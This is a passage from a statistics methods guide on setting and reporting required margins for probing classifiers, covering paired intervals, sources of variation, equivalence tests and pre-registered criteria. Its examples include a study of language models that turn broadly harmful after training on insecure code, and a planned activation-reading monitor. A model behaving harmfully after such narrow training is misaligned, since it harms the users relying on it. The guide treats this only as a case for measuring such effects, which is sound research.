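| Electrodes that record eye movements | 0.1707 | 0.1544 | 0.048 |

All three results pass with the same p-value, but the second exceeds its best shuffle by only 0.0044, and a 21st shuffle could easily have scored higher. A significant margin also does not identify the source of a signal. The third result comes from eye electrodes, which are not placed to record speech areas of the brain. In the first data set, decoding the spoken word from two electrodes at the lips reached an accuracy of 0.743, far above the accuracy from the whole scalp.

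The first half of the rule needs an exception for controls that should score above chance. One example is Ben-Ami and colleagues' floor of 0.578, which comes from shuffling within groups. Another is a null distribution of best layers, which averages above 0.5, as the medical results show. If the design explains the higher score, the researcher should keep the control and use the higher floor; otherwise, she should look for a leak.

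The 95th percentile can be a lenient threshold when there are few shuffles. With 50 shuffles and the usual interpolation, a score can exceed it even though three shuffled scores are higher. Adding 1 to both counts gives p = (3 + 1)/(50 + 1), or about 0.078. Adeika and Osuagwu also calculate p-values this way, and requiring p ≤ 0.05 avoids the problem.

### When the floor has its own error

The text floor of 0.64 was measured on the same 200 statements, so it has sampling error too. Testing whether 0.71 is significantly above a fixed value of 0.64 would ignore that error. The researcher should instead estimate the difference between the two classifiers with a paired analysis, since both were tested on the same statements.

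Statements that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference. Suppose that on 25% of the statements, exactly one classifier is correct.

| | Text classifier correct | Text classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe correct | 110 | 32 |
| Probe wrong | 18 | 40 |

The probe gains 32 answers and loses 18, a net lead of 14 out of 200, or 0.07. With q for the share of statements on which only one classifier is correct, d for the difference in accuracy and n for the number of test statements,

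standard error = √[(q − d²) / n]

This is √[(0.25 − 0.0049)/200], or 0.035. The 95% interval is 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.035, which runs from about 0.00 to 0.14.

The lower end of the interval is actually 0.001, but the researcher should not rely on its being just above zero. In an exact test, 50 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 32 to 18 about 6.5% of the time. The two methods give different results at the 5% threshold because the interval is an approximation. Her evidence that the network adds something to the text is weak, though her evidence of a difference from the shuffled floor is very strong.

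The benefit of pairing depends on how often the classifiers agree. If one were right and the other wrong on 10% of the statements, the interval would shrink to about 0.03 to 0.11. If the researcher treated the scores as coming from separate samples, the interval would widen to about −0.02 to 0.16.

Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is cruder than testing the difference directly. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a direct test finds a significant difference at 2.8. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat intervals that don't overlap as a conservative sign of a real difference, and they warn that overlap does not show that two conditions are equal.

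Pairing measurements can make a difference easier to detect, as in Nadaf's study of language models that start to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Nadaf measured how strongly the first training step pushed a model towards harmful answers, once with insecure code and once with the same code presented as teaching material. Across 75 clusters of prompts, the two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.99, so most of the variation was common to both and cancelled in the differences between them.

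The difference was positive in 69% of the clusters, and p was at its lower limit of 0.0001. But in a random pair of measurements, one from each condition, the insecure code has the higher value only about 54% of the time. Nadaf calls the effect consistent rather than large. A tiny p-value is evidence that a margin isn't due to chance, but not that it is big enough to matter.

### Four sources of variation

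An interval describes only the kinds of variation that its calculation includes. For probes there are at least four.

| What varies | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Test items | Resample the test items and recalculate the scores |
| Training examples | Refit the probe on new or resampled training sets |
| Random seeds | Refit on the same data from a different random start |
| Control draws | Repeat the shuffles, random directions or untrained networks |

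Researchers should resample related test items as a group. Mishra and colleagues resampled whole facts, so the correct and incorrect versions of a fact always entered or left the sample together. Nadaf counted each prompt cluster as one observation, however many answers the model generated for it, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another.

Ignoring such groups can make a sample look much larger than it is. If n items come in groups of m, and answers within a group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is roughly n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Suppose the invented test set had 20 documents with ten statements each, and ρ were 0.2. Its 200 statements would be equivalent to about 71 independent ones, and the one-layer threshold would rise from 0.565 to about 0.60.

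To test whether the length of a sentence vector carries information, Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, replaced each vector with a random one of the same length. They retrained every probe 50 times with new seeds and noise, and calculated a 99% interval for the average score. If two intervals overlapped, they did not count the difference as significant.

GloVe is an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. A probe for which of 1,000 words a sentence contained had an AUROC of 0.5040 ± 0.0011 when given only the length of the GloVe vectors, and 0.5006 ± 0.0009 when given completely random vectors. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference of 0.0034 counts as real under the paper's rule. But all 50 runs used the same sentences, so more retraining would narrow both intervals further without showing whether the difference would hold for new sentences. A probe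 for sentence length scored 0.5481 with only vector length and 0.4999 with random vectors, and this larger gap is much less likely to depend on the sample of sentences.

Zare's intervals have the opposite limitation. In the main analysis of Alzheimer's disease versus frontotemporal dementia, REVE scored 9.6 points above simple signal features, and resampling people gave an interval from −3.2 to 23.4. Zare notes that the equivalent intervals for BIOT keep the predictions fixed, so they leave out the effects of refitting the models, choosing the comparison features and drawing new random weights.

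Cross-validation folds have overlapping training sets, so their scores are not independent, and the standard deviation across them is easy to misuse as a measure of uncertainty. *Learning to Read Out* describes its fold standard deviations as variation between splits, not between independent training runs.

Hardware can also add noise. Zare ran the LaBraM network five times on identical input and got AUROCs with a standard deviation of 0.007, because one operation was not deterministic on the hardware. Mishra and colleagues warn that recomputing activations on different graphics chips reproduces their AUROCs only to within about 0.02. A margin of 0.01 between runs on two machines could therefore come from the hardware alone.

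The invented researcher can combine independent sources of noise by adding their variances. Suppose she refits both classifiers on many new training sets and finds that the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.02 from the change in training examples alone. Her standard error becomes √(0.035² + 0.02²), or about 0.04, and the interval for her 0.07 margin widens to between −0.01 and 0.15.

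Whether a researcher should include variation between training sets depends on her claim. If she claims that this particular probe beats this particular text classifier, the test items are the main source of error. If she claims that probes trained this way beat text classifiers, she has to include the variation between training sets as well.

### How many test items are enough

Rearranging the formula for the paired standard error gives the number of test items needed for an interval of d ± h:

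n = (1.96 / h)² × (q − d²)

To get a half-width h of 0.03 with the same difference and rate of disagreement, the researcher needs about 1,050 test statements. That is more than five times as many as she has, because halving an interval's width takes four times as much data. If the margin stayed at 0.07, the new interval would run from 0.04 to 0.10.

More test items do not reduce the variation from training. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.02, the half-width of the confidence interval for the broader claim cannot fall below about 0.04, even with an unlimited test set. Narrowing the interval further would require averaging over several training sets.

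Mishra and colleagues' results show how test-set size affects the uncertainty of a score. Their probe on Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.802 on 200 textbook-style statements, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.86. On 40 statements from another medical exam, a probe for the same model scored 0.797, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 0.92, which is compatible with both a weak probe and an excellent one.

A small test set also makes it easy to miss a real margin. If the true difference between the invented classifiers is 0.07, repeating the experiment with 200 new statements would give an interval above zero only about half the time. To raise that chance to 80%, she would need about 390 statements. She should do this calculation before collecting the data, since afterwards she can only report an inconclusive result.

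Adeika and Osuagwu tested what their classifiers could miss. In recordings of people imagining words, they weakened the brain rhythms between 8 and 30 Hz by a known amount, in a pattern that depended on the word. They counted an effect as detected only if the average accuracy reached the binomial threshold of 0.303, at least eight of the ten participants reached it individually, and a test across the group gave p < 0.05.

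A linear classifier based on signal power detected a change of 0.54 microvolts. For a change half that size, its average accuracy was 36.5%, well above the threshold, but only seven participants passed. EEGNet, a small neural network, detected nothing when trained and tested on the same person, even at 4.31 microvolts, where the linear classifier was 98% accurate. A chance-level score from EEGNet in that setting would therefore be very weak evidence that the signal was absent.

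A researcher can test how weak a signal her probe can detect by adding a small vector to the activations of randomly chosen statements and checking whether the probe can identify those statements. If the probe misses vectors of a certain size, its failure to beat the floor on the real labels does not rule out a signal of that size.

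## How large the margin must be and how to report it

A margin can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. Suppose a probe has an accuracy of 0.65 and a text classifier 0.64, and exactly one of them is correct on 25% of the statements. With 200 test statements, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.06 to 0.08. With 10,000, it runs from just above 0 to 0.02, so the margin is significant but is still only one extra correct answer in a hundred. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, notes that with its more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter would give an interval that excludes chance.

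One remedy is to require a minimum effect as well as a small p-value. Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) did this in *INTENSE* when they tested which mouse brain cells respond to which behaviours. They counted a cell as selective only if p was below 0.001 and its activity carried at least 0.04 bits more information about the behaviour than the average for time-shifted data. For two normally distributed quantities, 0.04 bits corresponds to a correlation of 0.23, or about 5% of the variance. They added the 0.04-bit minimum because some statistically significant relationships were too weak to interpret.

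The minimum effect also reduced false positives. In three kinds of data with no real relationship, 3.4 to 6.4 pairs per thousand passed the p-value test alone, but at most 0.6 per thousand passed both tests. The p-value was too lenient because the time-shifted runs did not repeat the search for the best delay between brain activity and behaviour. A minimum effect can partly make up for an incomplete control like this, but repeating the search fixes the problem more directly.

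### Four ways to state a margin

A required margin needs a unit, and the table gives four. For the first three, it compares the invented probe's 0.71 with the text classifier's 0.64.

| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points above the floor | 100 × (0.71 − 0.64) | 7 points |
| Share of the control's error removed | 1 − 0.29/0.36 | 19% |
| Share of headroom recovered, with a ceiling of 1 | (0.71 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) | 19% |
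| Standard deviations of the null distribution | (score − average control score)/standard deviation of control scores | Depends on how much the control varies |

Percentage points are the easiest unit to understand, but they don't account for how much room the floor leaves for improvement. A 10-point gain from 0.50 to 0.60 removes 20% of the errors, while a 2-point gain from 0.95 to 0.97 removes 40%. Burns used the share of errors removed when he defended CCS by comparing error rates of 25% and 5%. Near the ceiling, this unit can make a few answers look important. On 200 statements, going from 0.98 to 0.99 removes half of the errors, which is only two answers.

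Error removal also works when the score is an error in physical units, such as kilometres. Liétard and colleagues used it for probes that predicted the coordinates of cities, and took the average error on permuted targets as the control. Their neural-network probes removed 67% of the control's error with Word2Vec, an older set of fixed word vectors, and 42% with GPT-2.

Error reduction, as a share of the control's error, can rise because the control got worse. When Liétard and colleagues used linear probes to predict the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of the six models, at 37%. Its actual error was the largest, but the reduction was high because its control did especially badly. Word2Vec had an error reduction of −24%, which means its error was 24% larger than its control's. Researchers who report this share should also report both errors.

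The share of headroom recovered and the share of error removed are equal in the invented example because the ceiling is 1, which makes the headroom equal to the text classifier's error rate, 0.36. With a ceiling of 0.90, the share of headroom recovered would rise to 27%, but the share of error removed would stay at 19%. When the ceiling is unknown, the share of error removed is the more cautious figure, since for a positive margin it cannot exceed the share of headroom recovered.

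The number of standard deviations measures how unusual a score is, and it grows as the control scores vary less. With shuffled labels, adding test items is enough to reduce that variation. The invented margin of 0.21 over shuffled labels is about 6 standard deviations with 200 independent test statements and would be about 60 with 20,000.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models should use tools instead of reasoning at length, reports one comparison with differences of more than 30 standard deviations for every model. It warns against reading this as an ordinary effect size, because the standard deviation came from three runs that differed only through randomness on the server.

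Some researchers also report a score as a multiple of chance, which works badly when chance is tiny. Rabby and Auer (2026) found this in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*. They trained a network to predict a missing part of a scientific article and tested whether its prediction could identify the right article among 57,903. One of their scores was the average of 1 divided by the right article's rank. Chance on that score was about 0.0002, so sampling noise would have dominated any score divided by chance. Their main score is the number of bits that the network's ranking recovers, out of a maximum of 14.379.

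### Grounds for a required margin

The most direct way to set the margin is to use the smallest difference that would change a conclusion or a decision. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to build a monitor that reads a network's activations, which would be more expensive than one that reads only text. Before testing, she decides that it is worth building only if it correctly classifies at least five more statements per hundred than the text monitor, so her required margin in accuracy is 0.05.

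*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) does not use probes, but it set its threshold in a similar way. It tested whether eight models in one group were equivalent, and it treated differences of less than 5 points as negligible for choosing a model because this group was 30 to 48 points away from another group. It repeated the test with limits of 3 and 7 points.

The margin can also be based on how much the score varies for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as the random seed. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that send each token through different parts of the network. In one design, changing only the seed changed the prediction loss by 0.013, with an interval that excluded zero. A researcher who required only a significant difference could have mistaken this for an effect of the design.

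*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) bases its margin on variation between layers. It tested whether small neural-network probes and linear probes perform equally well on ten language models, and treated differences of up to 0.03 in a partial correlation as negligible. This margin is twice 0.015, the paper's measured tolerance for variation in scores across the top three layers. A margin can also be based on variation between prompts, but it may need to be much larger, since the choice of framing could reverse conclusions about evaluation awareness.

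If a researcher can simulate data without the property, she can measure how high the score gets on that data and require a higher score than that. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, did this for the language model Ouro-1.4B. The model solved problems of the form a + b − c, and Merin tested whether its activations contained the unwritten sum a + b. A network that only mixes its inputs can also make a + b readable, so Merin measured whether the signal changed with the operation when "gave her more stickers" became "took some of her stickers".

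Merin generated 420 sets of artificial activations that contained the inputs and a generic mixture of them, but no separate sum. The highest score among them was 0.19. Merin multiplied this by 1.5 and rounded up to get a required score of 0.30, which none of 420 new artificial sets reached. Ouro scored 0.63. On an earlier version of the test, Ouro scored 0.157 but mixing alone could reach 0.14, which a comparison with zero would have missed. The threshold depends on how realistic the artificial activations are, and Merin cautions that real activations may mix inputs in other ways.

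Researchers can also base the margin on the size of the effect in a known positive case. Ouro can run its layers up to four times, and on 200 school mathematics problems its accuracy was 16.5 points higher after four runs than after one. Merin decided in advance that the gain on versions with new names and numbers should be at least half as large, or 8.25 points. The gain was 6.4 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 10.0, so Merin called the result unclear. The fraction is still a choice, but readers can inspect the effect on which the requirement is based.

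A positive case also shows whether the test could have detected a signal. Rabby and Auer's trained network recovered 0.00 bits. They then trained a predictor with the same architecture on the same fixed input features, and it recovered 14.220 bits, or 98.9% of the maximum, on the same test. The data and the test therefore did not cause the first result. Merin adds that a positive case supports a negative result only if its signal is about as strong as the one under study.

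### A decision rule with three outcomes

A required margin does not remove sampling error, so the researcher should compare it with the whole interval for the margin.

- If the lower end of the interval is above the required margin, accept the claim.
- If the upper end is below the required margin, reject the claim.
- Otherwise, call the result undecided.

The interval for the invented margin over the text classifier runs from 0.00 to 0.14, which includes the required 0.05, so the result is undecided. She would need about 2,350 test statements to raise the lower end to 0.05 if the estimate and the rate of disagreement stayed the same. She would need about 4,800 to have an 80% chance of acceptance if the true margin is 0.07. Confirming that a margin exceeds the required one takes a lot of data when the expected margin is close to it.

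A weaker rule is to accept the claim if the estimate exceeds the required margin and the interval excludes zero. The invented probe would narrowly pass, because its estimate of 0.07 is above 0.05 and the unrounded lower end of its interval is 0.001. But if the true margin were exactly 0.05, about half of all estimates would exceed 0.05 by chance. The rule used by Pospelov and colleagues has the same weakness, since it compares the estimated information with 0.04 bits without allowing for the estimate's uncertainty. Their rule can still be reasonable for screening thousands of pairs before studying a few more closely.

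Rejecting the claim means the margin is smaller than required, not that it is zero. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether compressing a model makes it worse, commits in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence.

A researcher can use an equivalence test to show that two scores are practically equal. She chooses a limit and checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between minus and plus that limit. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. The invented probe and text classifier would pass only with a limit of about 0.13 or more, which is too wide to support a claim of practical equality.

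The limit also has to be smaller than any effect the researcher wants to rule out. *The Deterministic Horizon* used 5 points both as its limit and as its threshold for saying that models' preferences had an effect. It acknowledges that passing the test is therefore compatible with an effect at that threshold.

Merin uses separate thresholds for acceptance and rejection. One experiment tested whether a language model carries an intermediate result forward to its answer. Merin replaced the activations at five positions in one arithmetic problem with those from another, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. The result counted as positive if the answer changed as predicted in at least 10% of pairs and the interval excluded zero. It counted as negative if the interval's upper bound was below 2%.

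In two versions of the experiment where both problems had the same answer, the shares were 0.3% and 0.2%, with upper bounds below 1%, so the results were negative. When the answers differed, the shares were 8.1% and 8.3%, which Merin calls unclear. Enough data will settle almost any question when there is a single threshold, but with two, a true effect of 5% remains unclear however precisely a researcher measures it. Using two thresholds is useful when such an effect would be too large to dismiss but too small to support the claim.

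Merin also has a fourth label, "unscorable", for tests in which the positive control fails or the model answers too few questions correctly. Without this label, a broken test could look like evidence against the claim.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Researchers who choose the required margin after seeing the scores can always find one that the probe passes. Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, avoided this in a test of Geneformer, scGPT and UCE, three networks trained on gene activity. They used each network's outputs to predict how strongly switching off a gene changes a cell, and scored the predictions by R².

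Before testing Geneformer, they set two requirements for a strong result. The network had to beat a baseline built directly from gene-activity measurements by at least 0.020, and random features of the same size by at least 0.050. Each margin had to hold on average and in at least four of five training seeds. They later applied the same rule to the other two networks. These are the results for Geneformer in two types of human cell.

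| | RPE1 cells | K562 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer R² | 0.836 | 0.794 |
| Baseline R² | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Average margin over the baseline | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Seeds with a margin of at least 0.020 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Average margin over random features | 0.178 | 0.252 |
| Seeds with a margin of at least 0.050 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Geneformer missed the first requirement in both cell types. In K562 cells its average margin was large enough, but too few seeds passed. The 95% intervals for the margins over the baseline were −0.006 to 0.016 in RPE1 cells and 0.017 to 0.044 in K562 cells. Under the rule with three outcomes, a required margin of 0.020 would lead to rejection in RPE1 cells and no decision in K562 cells. Shoeibi and Yousefi did not use their intervals this way. They calculated them afterwards by resampling the test data, while their seed requirement tests whether the result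 holds after retraining.

Five seeds are too few to answer that question precisely. Even if 80% of all possible seeds would exceed the threshold, a sample of five would include three or fewer that do about 26% of the time. The K562 result, in which three seeds exceeded the threshold, is therefore weak evidence that the margin is unstable.

A fixed rule can also hide differences. All three networks received the same label, "partial external replication", in both cell types. But in K562 cells, UCE scored 0.079 below the baseline, while Geneformer scored 0.029 above it. UCE received the label because it beat random features. A researcher should therefore report the margins along with any label.

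Before computing any results, Rabby and Auer saved a file containing every threshold that turns a measurement into a verdict, and they did not revise it. They also required their software to pass 20 checks before it measured anything. For example, a perfect ranking had to recover the maximum number of bits, and a predictor that gave every item the same score had to have an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

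Few language-model probing papers from 2025 and 2026 appear to justify a numerical margin in advance. Merin's is the clearest exception, but Merin discloses that an early study narrowly missed its required score and that the threshold for the next study was set afterwards.

A more common approach is to fix the test in advance but require only a margin above zero. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) did this when testing whether a language model's activations contain information about a path it could have taken but didn't. The probe had to beat several controls, and the lower end of the interval for each margin had to be above zero. The probe got both members of a pair right in 2% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice, so it would have failed with any positive required margin.

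The numerical threshold Sion first planned for a later experiment was wrong. Each pair had two situations with opposite correct answers, and the plan took chance to be getting both right in 25% of pairs. That figure assumes the two answers are independent. A probe that answers at random but always gives opposite answers within a pair gets both right half the time, so it could have seemed to perform well above chance. Simulations revealed the problem before Sion collected the activations, and Sion switched to accuracy on single situations, where chance is 50%. The probe scored 52.1% (p = 0.18).

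### Is any fixed number arbitrary?

Another researcher could defend a required margin of 0.03 or 0.08 instead of 0.05. Fixing the margin in advance stops researchers from adjusting it to suit the result, but gives no reason for choosing that number over another. Shoeibi and Yousefi, for example, defend their seed requirement by pointing to the record that they fixed it before looking at the test data.

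A researcher who gives no minimum margin is still judging how large the margin must be. If she requires only statistical significance, she has in effect set the minimum to zero, which is hard to defend when the test set is large. If she calls a margin "substantial" without giving a number, readers cannot check her threshold.

Some results depend more than others on the required margin. Geneformer beat random features by at least 0.178 on average, so its average would have passed with a required margin of 0.050, 0.100 or 0.150. But judged by the interval, its margin over the baseline in K562 cells would be accepted with a requirement of 0.015, undecided at 0.020 and rejected at 0.050. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* tested its ten pairs of models with several limits and found five pairs equivalent at 0.02 and all ten at 0.03. A reader who saw only the result at 0.03 would not know how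 much it depended on the limit.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids choosing a limit. It reports the tightest limit within which its data would support equivalence with chance. For an AUROC of θ at or above 0.5 with standard error SE, this is

θ − 0.5 + 1.645 × SE

where 1.645 corresponds to the usual 5% level. For example, an AUROC of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.006 gives a limit of about 0.02. A reader who considers 0.03 negligible can then treat the score as equivalent to chance, and one who cares about differences of 0.01 cannot.

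Someone still has to decide how small an effect must be to count as negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, therefore treats limits derived from its data as bounds on the effect rather than as proof of equivalence. In one replication the limit was ±0.427, so wide that the paper considers the result inconclusive.

Reporting the interval gives readers most of what they need to judge a probe by their own required margin. With the invented interval, a reader would accept the probe if that margin is below about 0.00, reject it if the margin is above 0.14, and reach no decision in between. The researcher should still state her own margin of 0.05, since she has to decide whether to build the monitor.

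### A reporting template

A report should include controls that failed, because they affect how far readers can trust the floor. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a probe had to detect where researchers had altered a model's activations. When they altered nothing, the probe should have scored at chance, but in two conditions it was right 77 and 76 times out of 540, which is above chance (p = 0.014 and 0.018). The paper reports both results as unexplained, notes that the significance test was added afterwards, and compares its other scores with these two as well as with chance.

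Merin also reports replacing the first version of the operation test after it failed on a case where the model certainly computes the value. One model then answered too few questions correctly to serve as a control for the new version, so Merin replaced that model and disclosed that the change came after this failure.

Changes to the plan need a date or at least a place in the order of events. *Before the Word* (2026), a study of how small language models process names, lists its changes in a table. It states that the researchers decided to change one comparison after learning the group sizes but before taking any measurements with the main set of prompts. It also says that its plan was an internal file with a digital fingerprint rather than an entry in a public registry, so readers know how far they can verify it.

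The template below is filled in for the invented example. The failed control and the changes are new details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | This linear probe classifies new statements more accurately than this text classifier, by more than 0.05 |
| Data | 1,000 balanced statements, 800 for training and 200 for testing |
| Choice of layer | One of 32 layers, by cross-validation on the training statements |
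| Required margin | 0.05, fixed before testing, because a smaller gain would not justify the cost of a monitor that reads activations |
| Decision rule | Accept, reject or undecided, from the 95% interval |
| Main result | 0.71 against 0.64, which is 7 points or 19% of the control's error; interval 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Verdict | Undecided |
| Variation outside the interval | New training sets, which would widen it to between −0.01 and 0.15 |
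| Failed control | The first shuffled runs averaged 0.55 because the code chose the layer by its test score |
| Changes after seeing results | Corrected the choice of layer and reran everything, which lowered the probe from 0.74 to 0.71 and the shuffled average to 0.50 |
| | Added word pairs to the text classifier, which raised the floor from 0.61 to 0.64 |
| Analysis added afterwards | A classifier with both text and activations scored 0.73 |
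| Data needed to settle the claim | About 4,800 new test statements, for an 80% chance of acceptance if the true margin is 0.07 |

A second table lists each floor with its claim. The first two claims are only that a margin exists, so they require a margin above zero. The interval for the untrained network assumes that on 30% of the statements, exactly one of the two probes is correct.

| Claim | Control and floor | Margin | 95% interval | Required | Verdict |
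|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labels are associated with the activations | Shuffled labels, 999 runs: 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.15 to 0.27 | Above 0 | Accept |
| The trained network does better than this untrained copy | Untrained network, one copy: 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.18 | Above 0 | Accept |
| The probe beats the text classifier by a useful amount | Text alone: 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.14 | 0.05 | Undecided |

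The second claim is limited to "this untrained copy" because the researcher drew random weights only once. She made her corrections after seeing scores on the test statements, so the statements in the last row of the template should be ones she has not used before.
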